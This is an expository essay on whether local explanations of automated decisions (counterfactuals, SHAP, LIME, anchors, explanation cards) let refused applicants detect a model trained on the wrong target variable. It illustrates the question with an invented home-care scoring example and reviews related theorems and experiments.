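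Suppose the model that predicts fatigue for Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, is right for 95% of people. To challenge its prediction, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%, which requires him to know about vegan diets, iron deficiency, anaemia and his own condition. Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio, would discover the mistake if her counterfactual named a limit that she already met, but it might be about something else. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could catch the error more reliably by showing her its records and asking whether they were right.

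All three depend on getting the right counterfactual, and many counterfactuals are true of any refusal. Behm might have succeeded with a better test result, more work experience or a doctorate. Huang and Grote imagine another applicant, Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. A program that searches for the smallest change might report only the extra year. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, however large the program's measure makes that change.

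Checking combinations of traits makes the search longer. An employer's model might reject an applicant it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only the applicant's race or only their sex would not have changed the decision. With $n$ yes-or-no traits there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to check, so three traits require seven checks and ten require 1,023.

Huang and Grote argue that one of these less obvious counterfactuals matters to a challenge when the feature it changes is inadmissible and the decision depends on that feature robustly enough. This helps Kenji but not the home-care applicant. Her earlier visits are admissible, and she objects to what the office uses them to predict.

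### Who chooses the explanation

A short explanation cannot include everything, so someone has to choose what goes in. Barocas and colleagues argue that this choice gives organisations a new kind of power over the people they refuse. For example, a lender explaining how to qualify for a loan could describe what would get the applicant a low interest rate, or what would get her a higher rate that earns the lender more. They also warn that explaining a refusal by the easiest change that would have reversed it can hide that the decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as her race, and leave her believing that the result was under her control.

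Huang and Grote report that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025) use the term *explanation hacking* for when an organisation picks, from many true explanations, the one that suits it best. The home-care office could truthfully tell the applicant that having three visits a week last year would have changed the result, or that living alone would have. The first might make her suspicious, while the second sounds like a sensible judgement about need.

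The office could send the second explanation without meaning to mislead her. A program that looks for practical advice will leave out past events, such as last year's visits, because nobody can change them. A filter meant to make explanations more useful would then remove the best clue to the target variable. Researchers have also built explanations that deliberately disguise a model, but an office could disguise one simply by choosing which true statements to send.

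Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that organisations give the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote find this too limited, because Kenji has a valid complaint even if race wasn't the main reason for his rejection. But the proposal has some merit when the target variable is wrong. Past visits are probably among the best predictors of future hours, so an honest account of the main reason could well mention them.

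### Several questions and a caseworker

Huang and Grote's own remedy is to let the person affected by a decision ask the questions. She would put several counterfactuals to the model, chosen to fit her suspicions, with help from a caseworker who has legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life better than anyone but needs a good doctor's questions to work out which part of it is relevant.

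They developed this remedy mainly for forbidden features and errors about individuals, but it could also help when the objective is wrong. Suppose the woman who lives with her son can ask the home-care model three questions.

| "Would you have approved me if ..." | If the model predicts need | If the model predicts hours delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I had the same health but had received three visits a week?" | Possibly, since past visits are some evidence of need | Very likely, since people with many visits tend to go on getting them |
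| "I could no longer wash or dress myself?" | Very likely | Perhaps not, if relatives usually did this work and the logs show few hours |
| "I had the same health but lived alone?" | Likely, since she would have no help at home | Likely, since the office's carers would have to do more |

She would learn very little from the third question, and the answer to either of the others would not be conclusive on its own. But if extra visits led to approval and a serious loss of independence did not, she would have good reason to suspect that the model's decisions depend more on past service than on need. That should be enough to start a review. A caseworker who had seen the same pattern among other people with family carers could make a much stronger case.

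The number of questions has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Barocas and colleagues add that firms are unlikely to adopt tools that reveal their models. Huang and Grote also suggest giving people a *model card*, a short document about a model's performance and design, and extending it to cover the features that matter most on average. The card would help applicants choose their questions. But a caseworker is expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

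### Whether a wrong target is an individual's complaint

Huang and Grote treat a wrong target variable as a matter for justifying the whole model, not for challenges to individual decisions. On their account, experts produce the evidence for that justification by testing, documenting and monitoring the model, and the public is entitled to assurance that the experts have done this properly.

This division has advantages. A wrong target affects everyone the model scores, so revoking one decision doesn't correct it, and few applicants could carry out the statistical checks. The division also puts the burden of proof on the organisation, whereas in an individual challenge the refused person has to find the error herself.

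Yet the division leaves some people without an obvious complaint. When Huang and Grote discuss Yaojun, they assume that somebody has already established the model's general accuracy. Suppose the home-care model predicts hours correctly for 95% of applicants. Yaojun argues that he is among the other 5%. A frail man whose daughter looks after him is among the 95%, because the model correctly predicted that he would receive few hours. His file contains no mistake and the model used no forbidden feature, so he can't use Behm's, Yaojun's or Aisha's argument, even though the office refused him for a bad reason.

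Behm's case also shows that the two kinds of complaint are hard to separate. Part of his objection was that the personality test had no bearing on his work. If the test reveals little about how anyone performs in such jobs, every applicant who took it can make the same objection, and the employer has to defend the whole system to answer Behm.

Huang and Grote say that their list of errors isn't exhaustive, and their triggering standard could cover the frail man's case. They mention a broader account by Alfrink and colleagues (2023) that includes many of the concerns they assign to justification, but they prefer to keep the two apart because each may need different information. That is a good reason to make the organisation prove that its target is sound, but not to stop a refused person from starting the inquiry. If she can't start it, a target that the developers never questioned may stay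 in place.

### Advice that takes the objective for granted

Recourse, or advice on how to get a different decision, leaves even less room for doubts about the objective. Someone who hears that one more internship would have got her an interview can use the advice only if she accepts that the employer will keep counting internships. Huang and Grote, like Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, object that such advice makes her responsible for changing, which is misleading if the decision itself was wrong.

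If she follows the advice and succeeds, she no longer has a refusal to contest. The objective may even get worse. If the home-care office's applicants learn that more visits lead to approval, and those with time and confidence press for them, the logs used to train the office's next model will reflect their persistence as well as their need.

The advice in an explanation can sometimes reveal the system's objective. A credit card company that wants customers to pay interest would have to advise a careful applicant to leave part of her bill unpaid each month. Barocas and colleagues report a common view that explanations should never recommend harmful or irrational steps, such as earning less. A company that filtered out such suggestions would spare people bad advice but also hide the clearest sign of what it was trying to maximise.

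### The comparison with human decisions

Critics of the right to explanation object that nobody holds human decision-makers to this standard. As Huang and Grote summarise the objection, the right demands more transparency than people expect of service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. A tired caseworker can refuse an applicant for reasons she doesn't recognise, then write a respectable letter justifying the refusal. Babic and colleagues similarly describe the human mind as much like a black box.

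One reply is to accept the comparison between people and machines and expect more of people. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a "symmetry thesis", which holds that a decision being made by a machine gives us no special reason to have a right to explanation. On this view, we have a general moral right to an explanation whenever a choice significantly affects us and we don't understand it, whoever or whatever made the choice.

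The objection is also weaker against a request for the objective than against a request to explain a model's inner workings. An applicant can reasonably ask a caseworker which criterion she applied, even though nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain, and an appeal body can compare her answer with the rules. Asking for a model's target variable is asking for the same kind of information. Staff in a human office may use unofficial criteria, such as who complains most, that they would never put in writing. But the developers of a predictive model had to choose a target variable, so they should be able to name it.

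Some critics would rely on other safeguards. Huang and Grote report that Taylor (2024) would assess how these systems affect society, and that Grote and Paulo (2025) would have independent institutions establish the systems' safety, as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that such schemes leave out the individual's agency. But people who can examine thousands of decisions are much better placed to find a wrong target than someone who has seen only her own case.

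### Publishing the goal

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) propose that organisations disclose a system's goal itself and how they translated it into something measurable, which they call *design publicity*. Selbst and Barocas reach a similar position by considering the limits of intuition. A reader who can't tell whether a rule is reasonable may learn more from documents about how the developers arrived at it, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Babic and colleagues cite Henin and Le Métayer (2022) among those studying how organisations could provide justifications in practice.

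The home-care office's letters omit the model's purpose, its target variable and the source of its training labels. If the office published these facts in a notice, the frail man's daughter could see the problem at once, because she would know that the logs leave out the work she does herself. She would not need to learn anything about how the model had scored her father.

The notice wouldn't show how much hours and need had diverged. To measure that, the office would have to assess some applicants independently and compare their needs with the model's predictions. She also couldn't tell from the notice whether a clerk had entered her father's details wrongly or the model had relied on his postcode. She would still need an explanation of his case to find that out.

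## What can be proved from a local explanation

Unless the home-care office publishes its target variable, an applicant who has only her own letter must infer the objective from the explanation. Some wrong objectives are much easier to detect this way than others. Two small, invented scoring rules show why. Under both, the office sends a carer to anyone who scores 20 or more.

### Two invented scoring rules

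The contacts rule adds up two numbers:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{past care contacts} + \text{difficulty}$$

A contact is a visit or call from the office in the past month, and difficulty is a rating from 0 to 10 of how hard the person finds everyday tasks. Contacts count double because past clients with many contacts went on to receive many hours of care. A woman with four contacts and a difficulty of 8 scores 16, so the office refuses her.

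Her letter could truthfully say that two more contacts would have brought her to 20, which reads as slightly odd advice. But if she asked what would have happened had her difficulty been 10, the worst possible rating, she would learn that her score would have been 18 and the office would still have refused her. The office would therefore refuse someone who can do nothing for herself and has only four contacts, yet accept someone with ten contacts and no difficulty at all. The applicant needs no expertise to see the problem, because the office has announced that it wants to help the people who can least manage alone.

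The diagnosis rule gives 2 points for dementia and 7 for each physical condition. A man with dementia and two physical conditions scores 16, and he reads in his letter that one more physical condition would have got him a carer. Dementia earns so few points only because most past clients with dementia lived with a relative who watched over them, so the office logged few hours. Weights trained on need would have given dementia 6 points, and the man would have scored 20 and got his carer. The explanation in his letter still sounds sensible, because sicker people need more help.

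Further questions about the decision won't help him. He can ask about a third physical condition (accepted), only one (refused), or two without dementia (refused). Weights trained on need would produce the same three answers. The two sets of weights lead to different decisions only for people with dementia and exactly two physical conditions, and he already knows that the office refuses them.

Even if the office showed him the points, he would have to know how many points dementia should be worth, and he can't work that out from a promise to help the neediest. He needs a standard from outside the model, such as a nurse's assessment of how much help people with dementia require, or his wife's experience that she can't leave him alone for an hour.

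### What one explanation is worth as evidence

As with the search for a counterfactual, the outcomes in the training records affect an explanation only through the model's weights. If a model trained on hours and a model trained on need had identical weights, their explanations and decisions would also be identical, so the wrong target would do no harm. When the weights differ, an explanation is evidence about the objective only to the extent that the reader would expect a different explanation from a model trained on the right target.

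Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise. Let $W$ be the claim that the objective is wrong and $E$ the explanation she receives:

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(\text{not } W \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid \text{not } W)}$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how often a system with the wrong objective and a system with the right one would produce this explanation. If both would produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and her belief should not change, however clear and accurate the explanation is.

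Suppose the applicant starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the objective is wrong, which means odds of 1 to 19. Her letter is slightly strange, and a system with a wrong objective is 1.2 times as likely to send such a letter as a system with the right one. Her odds become 1.2 to 19, which raises her estimate to about 6%. If she could collect thirty independent letters, each with the same ratio, the ratios would multiply to $1.2^{30}$, or about 237, and her estimate would reach about 93%.

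Thirty letters from one office aren't independent, though, because they all describe the same model. After a few, a careful reader could predict the rest. If the first letter were enough to predict the other twenty-nine, all thirty together would still have a ratio of 1.2, and her estimate would stay at 6%. Letters to applicants with different circumstances would add something, because they reveal other parts of the model. But someone who had worked out the whole formula would learn nothing from another letter, and would still have to judge how much likelier its weights are under a wrong objective than under a right one. For the diagnosis rule, that judgement again depends on knowing how much dementia should count.

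One well-chosen question can provide more evidence than many letters. Suppose that half of all systems with the wrong objective would refuse an applicant with the worst possible difficulty, compared with one in forty systems with the right objective. Such a refusal is then 20 times as likely from a system with the wrong objective, so learning of one raises a 5% belief that the objective is wrong to 51%, which is easily enough to justify a review.

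### From a strange explanation to an error nearby

Applicants use rules of thumb about how a sensible system would behave, as Selbst and Barocas pointed out, and don't calculate likelihood ratios. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what someone can prove when an explanation conflicts with such a rule, on the generous assumption that the rule is correct.

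They begin with a property that the decision-maker cares about but can't observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. Given a person's true features $x$, she has some true probability $p(x)$ of having that property, and the decision-maker accepts her if the probability is above a threshold $\tau$. In practice the decision-maker has only a recorded version of her features, $\tilde{x}$, and a model's estimate, $\hat{p}$:

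$$d(x) = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

Here $d$ is the decision that her features warrant, $\hat{d}$ is the decision she gets, and 1 means acceptance. This table lists the four strengths a complaint can have, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence that can support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about her, since she would in fact have repaid | Overruling evidence |
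| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one her true features warrant | Wrong feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision for somebody with a similar file | A counterfactual or an anchor, with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for somebody with a similar file | LIME, with a correct intuition |

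Counterfactuals conflict with *continuity*, the expectation that very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual describes a person much like the applicant who would get the opposite result. If the two should be treated alike, one of the results must be wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which.

A LIME explanation can conflict with *monotonicity*, the expectation that more of some feature should always help, or always hurt. If higher income should help and LIME gives income a negative weight, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. This holds only if LIME varies the features independently of each other and its simple formula fits the model closely enough that the average squared error is smaller than the variance the income term alone produces in the neighbourhood.

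Anchors can conflict with *reasons*, which are facts that should be enough to settle a case. Suppose an anchor shows that the model refuses 95% of nearby cases that meet certain conditions, and the applicant correctly claims that some other fact should guarantee acceptance. If the conditions and the fact both hold in more than 5% of nearby cases, the model must be refusing somebody it should accept.

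The applicant can't go further and conclude that the decision about her is wrong, as a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues shows. They imagine a single feature that runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment, so with a threshold of 0.5 the lender should accept everyone above 0.5. But the model's estimates rise to 1 when the feature is 0.5 and then fall, so the lender accepts only people between 0.25 and 0.75. The lender refuses an applicant at 0.2, and her counterfactual is a person just above 0.25, who would get the loan. She is right that the lender should treat them alike, but it should refuse both, so its error is in accepting the other person.

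The same model illustrates why LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Near 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as the feature rises. The true probability rises there, but the lender is still right to accept everyone in that range.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found such conflicts in a model trained on 1,000 German credit records. The model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382, and a LIME analysis confirmed that a larger request helped. The model was a decision tree grown without limit, and it was right in 68% of test cases. Accepting everyone would have been right in about 70%, the share of good risks in the data. The odd explanation therefore pointed to a real fault, but it was overfitting, meaning that the tree had learned accidental patterns in its training data, rather than a wrong target variable.

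Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Higher incomes usually make repayment more likely, but very high ones may come from irregular self-employment.

Still, an error that affects only other people is stronger evidence against an objective than against one decision. The woman with four contacts can show that the office would refuse a neighbour who also had four contacts and the worst possible difficulty. This doesn't prove that the office should have accepted her, but a wrong refusal of the neighbour is relevant to the objective because the objective applies to everyone. Most models make some errors, so she would need to show a pattern. She can do that here, because the office would refuse anyone with four contacts or fewer, however great their difficulty.

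### Stronger evidence against a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The most technical is *predictive multiplicity*, which is disagreement about one person among models that perform equally well overall. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only these choices, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would accept her. If she deserves the loan, 70 models are wrong about her. If she doesn't, 30 are. The lender has no reason to prefer the model it happened to use, so the chance that its decision is wrong is at least 30%. More generally,

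$$P(\hat{d} \neq d) \geq \min\{P(\hat{d} = 1),\ P(\hat{d} = 0)\}$$

where the probabilities range over the models that the process could have produced. The formula assumes that the lender has recorded her features correctly, and with only a few models the estimate tends to come out too low.

Wrong feature values are a simpler case. Aisha's bank recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If she can prove the right one, and the model would accept her with it, the bank must either reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To show this, she would need to see her data and run the model on corrected values.

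*Overruling evidence* is a relevant fact that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of her essay, and Yaojun could produce his diagnosis of thalassemia. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra information as well as possible will on average make no more mistakes than before, and usually fewer. But the model can't process a fact it has no input for, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence.

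These proposals are deliberately not designed to evaluate the decision-maker's aim. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that someone might object to the aim or the threshold, but they examine only whether a decision serves the organisation's adopted aim.

Because of that restriction, retraining on the same target can reveal that a decision depended on luck, but not that the target is wrong. They don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their theorem. Suppose the home-care office trains 100 models on its visit logs, and all of them predict few hours for the frail man whose daughter looks after him. No model would accept him, so the formula puts the chance of error at zero or more, which is true but useless. The office could easily present the 100 matching refusals as confirmation that it was right, but the models agree because they all learned from the same logs.

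Disagreement would be much more informative if the models had different targets. The office could ask nurses to assess some past clients, train another set of models on those assessments, and look for people about whom the two sets disagree. Given the weights in the diagnosis rule, the office would immediately find the man with dementia and two physical conditions.

A wrong target also limits the evidence people can use to overrule the model. Suppose the frail man tells the office that his daughter spends four hours a day looking after him. A caseworker judging his need will take this as strong evidence that he should have a carer, but one trying to improve the model's prediction will take it as confirmation that the office will deliver few hours.

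### When attributions reveal little about the model

For a weighted sum such as the contacts rule, SHAP scores are exact. If the average applicant has seven contacts and a difficulty of 5, the average score is 19. The woman's SHAP scores are then minus 6 for her contacts and plus 3 for her difficulty, which brings her to 16. She might well conclude from these correct numbers that the office gives her difficulty proper weight, but she can't see directly from them that the worst possible difficulty would have added only two more points.

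With more flexible models, attributions may not even reveal whether more of a feature would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is the adding-up property of SHAP scores. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

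In a model with a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the gap between the person's prediction and the average prediction. If her prediction equals the average, the score is zero, whether a small increase in the feature would raise her prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The general proof uses the same weakness. Fix how the model behaves near the applicant in any way you like, then change how it behaves for people quite unlike her until her attribution reaches any chosen number. Two models can then have the same attribution although a higher income would help her under one and hurt her under the other. The theorem concerns any rule for telling two such kinds of behaviour apart from the attribution alone:

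$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem applies only when the feature takes a continuous range of values, or at least many values, and the average includes people outside the applicant's immediate neighbourhood. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to represent the required functions, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not weighted sums. Because the theorem is about guarantees, it leaves open whether ordinary training tends to produce models that attributions describe well.

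Experiments on ordinary models were mostly discouraging. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of which were tables, including one of credit applications. They tested if attributions could reveal whether a prediction was sensitive to a feature at all, and in which direction to change that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the person's own sometimes did much better on the tables, though not on images. This is somewhat encouraging for loan and benefit decisions, whose files are tables, but there was no way to know in advance where a method would work.

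The later paper *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts its proof with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues and finds that attributions can fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scoring the whole group instead of each feature is a partial remedy that avoids this failure.

The most reliable alternative is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to detect that a 5% change in features can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the features do. For ten features together, about 20,000 queries detect this over 90% of the time. By the same formula, five queries are enough for a single feature. An applicant who wants to know whether greater difficulty would have helped her therefore needs only a handful of queries, which is far more practical than inferring the answer from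 SHAP scores.

### Comparing many people's explanations

Applicants could pool their letters, or a charity could collect them, to check whether the office's explanations fit its decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many letters this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region of similar cases where the rule should match the model. LIME and anchors fit this description, but SHAP doesn't, because it has no clear region. The auditor sees only a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations.

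To test one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people inside its region. The crucial quantity is therefore the *locality* $\lambda$, the share of the population that the smallest region covers. Whatever method an auditor uses, there are some models and explanations for which it fails at least a third of the time when the number of cases is below

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}}$$

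where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two error margins the auditor will tolerate, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small margins, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. A matching result shows that a number of cases of this order is also enough, so large regions make auditing feasible.

Suppose an explanation's region covers one applicant in 100,000, and the office receives 3,000 applications a year. On average, another applicant would fall in the region once every 33 years. Real regions can be much smaller when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case where the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives one answer for the middle sphere and another for the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population,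 where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

They chose this example to be difficult, and their lower bound is also a worst case, which applies when at least one feature varies continuously. Anchors on simple tables are much easier to audit because a short condition can cover many people. But they conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy.

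An audit of this kind checks only fidelity, so the home-care office could pass it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving an independent auditor more access, possibly including the training data. This would help reveal a wrong target, though for a reason that has little to do with their theorem. An auditor who opened the training data would find a column of logged hours where she expected a measure of need.

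### What a counterfactual lets people conclude

People may draw conclusions from a counterfactual explanation that don't follow from it, even when it is accurate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 wouldn't hurt her application (*monotonicity*) and that the advice will still work when she is two years older (*stability of the counterfactual*). She may also assume that people like her would get the same refusal and the same advice (*stability around the input*).

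All of these assumptions can fail while the counterfactual remains true. If the model has an irregular boundary between acceptance and refusal, $14,000 at the age of 32 may be an isolated spot where the bank would have said yes. Günther and colleagues prove that if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, meaning that it doesn't narrow down how the model treats other cases any further than the decision already did. Monotonicity alone doesn't help. Either kind of stability makes the counterfactual informative, although the stable region may be too small to be useful in practice.

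This builds on *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), from largely the same group, which showed that explanations of individual predictions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. SHAP scores have a similar problem. In a model of heart disease, Günther and colleagues found a patient whose predicted risk would have fallen if the patient were older, even though a plot of similar patients' SHAP scores rose with age. The plot didn't show how age changed the scores of other features.

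Their remedy is an *explanation card*, on which the organisation prints the explanation and its limits side by side. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that this works only if she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might alter the result. It also describes the similar applicants who would get the same refusal and advice. The warning about the checking account could well make her suspicious of the model, whereas the counterfactual alone would not. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether people understand the cards to future studies.

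The cards don't require an organisation to name its target variable, but the description of similar applicants could expose some wrong targets. Under the contacts rule, the woman's card might read, "We also refuse applicants with four contacts whose difficulty is 9 or 10, and two more contacts would have changed the result for them too." She would learn, without having to think of the question, that the office turns away people in the worst possible condition.

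Under the diagnosis rule, the man's card might read, "We also refuse applicants with two physical conditions who do not have dementia, and a third condition would have changed the result for them too." He would learn that his dementia had made no difference to the decision, a fact his original letter left out. His wife would probably object at once, but a reader who knew little about dementia might see nothing wrong.

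## Tests on models with known or disguised faults

Researchers can build a fault into a model and check whether explanations reveal it. Unlike applicants to the home-care office, who have to work out from a letter or two whether something is wrong with its model, the researchers already know the fault is there. These experiments are useful in addition to the proofs because people may miss a fault that an explanation could in principle expose.

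### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs and damaged it in several ways. For one version, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to use the background as a shortcut. When they gave it pictures of only sky or bamboo, it still sorted 97% of them by background.

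They then applied fifteen feature-attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For an image, these methods produce a heat map that marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer. The maps from all fifteen methods closely matched the pattern that the background produced on its own, with similarities between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. Anyone who knew that the task was to recognise animals had good reason to be suspicious after looking at a few of these maps.

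Another damaged version more closely resembles a model trained on a wrong target variable. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the bird and dog labels on 10% of the training pictures. For mislabelled pictures, they compared this classifier's heat maps with those from a classifier trained on the correct labels. The maps looked much alike, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. A heat map marks the parts of a picture that affected the classifier's output, and a beak can affect it just as much when the training label is "dog".

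The home-care office has the same kind of problem, since the fault is in its recorded outcomes while its letters are about the applicant's file. But random swaps are a milder fault because they push the classifier in no particular direction, and it still got 88% of test pictures right. The errors in the visit logs consistently count against people whose relatives look after them, which could distort the weights more and make the fault easier to see in the explanations.

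In a study, 54 people also played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures with the classifier's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling it. Most noticed that the maps for the background classifier highlighted an unexpected part of the picture. Even so, its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some people would have sold it. They rejected the classifier with swapped labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. A refused applicant usually can't check this way, because she has no correct answer to compare with the decision.

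Some attribution methods produced the same maps after researchers reset the weights in the network's upper layers, so those maps can't be evidence about anything those layers do. LIME and SHAP are not among these methods.

### Looking for a fault nobody has named

The researchers in that experiment knew about the bamboo. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. An engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

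The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. For example, a tag might appear on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

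If the tester already suspected the tag and chose a tagged X-ray, the attributions worked fairly well. On hand X-rays, the attributions scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map marking only the tag. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and sound models produced for these images, and concluded that the maps would not alert her. That conclusion is open to some dispute, because the two models' maps did differ. On the hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers count as weak. But the engineer has only one model, and she can't tell that its maps are unusual without a sound model's maps to compare them with.

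The attributions also gave false alarms. Maps for models without the fault often highlighted the tag, even though adding it rarely changed their predictions. A highlighted tag is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it appears.

Two other explanation methods had similar limits. *Concept activation* measures how much a concept named by the tester, such as "stripes", affects the model's prediction of a class. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only if the tester thought to check for them. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and it helped only when the tester picked an image containing the signal.

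The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment, again from 1 to 5. They warned one of two groups that a classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. Without explanations, both groups gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. With explanations, the unwarned group's median fell to 3. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and saw concept activation explanations.

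Adebayo and colleagues conclude that unwarned people didn't reject the faulty model, which is correct if the task is to decide whether to deploy it. For an applicant who only needs grounds for a review, the drop in its rating from 4 to 3 is more encouraging. With two of the three kinds of explanation, people still rated the normal classifier 4, so they weren't just becoming suspicious of everything. With the third, a ranking of training images, they rated both classifiers 3.

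*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful soon afterwards. It proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when the tester doesn't know the signal, and argued that some of them may be effective. But even if explanations from faulty and sound models differ measurably, a person who sees only one model still has to recognise which kind it is.

A refused applicant is usually in the same position as the unwarned group. Her explanation may also be like one for an untagged X-ray, because it covers only her own file and the fault may show only in files unlike hers.

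### Right answers from an unsound rule

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) uses an invented benefit that pays pensioners to visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions. She must have reached pension age, have paid four of the last five contributions, be married to the patient, be present in the country and have no more than £3,000 in capital. She must also live less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying in hospital, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

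Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could generate thousands of applicants with correct decisions and add 52 irrelevant facts to each file. Most refused applicants in the ordinary training data failed several conditions, so a network could get nearly 99% of cases right while ignoring two of the six conditions. To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers built test sets in which applicants met every condition except possibly one. The table gives the accuracy of their simplest networks.

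| Training data | Ordinary test | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and type of patient matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases in which refused applicants failed exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

On the distance condition, the first network did no better than approving everybody would have. The result was similar for Dutch tort law, which has more complicated rules. Networks trained on 500 cases were right 98% to 99% of the time on ordinary tests. But in cases where the law didn't hold the person responsible for the harm and every other condition for damages was met, they ordered payment 87.5% of the time.

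*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by the same researchers (Steging, Renooij and Verheij), tests whether LIME and SHAP could reveal these faults. Both methods could for the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Averaged over 500 applicants, the SHAP score for distance was level with those for the irrelevant facts, and sex and type of patient weren't among the top twenty.

SHAP gave distance and type of patient high scores for the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, as it should for a sound model. But the network combined these facts incorrectly and got more than a third of the cases that depended on them wrong. The scores measured how much the facts affected the network's decisions, but not whether the network used them according to the rule.

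The researchers also show the explanation for one 84-year-old woman, whom this network correctly approved. Her age, marriage and contributions had high scores, and a missed contribution counted slightly against her. The only hint of a fault was the low scores for distance and type of patient. A refusal notice that lists the four largest factors would leave out relevant facts like these that counted for too little.

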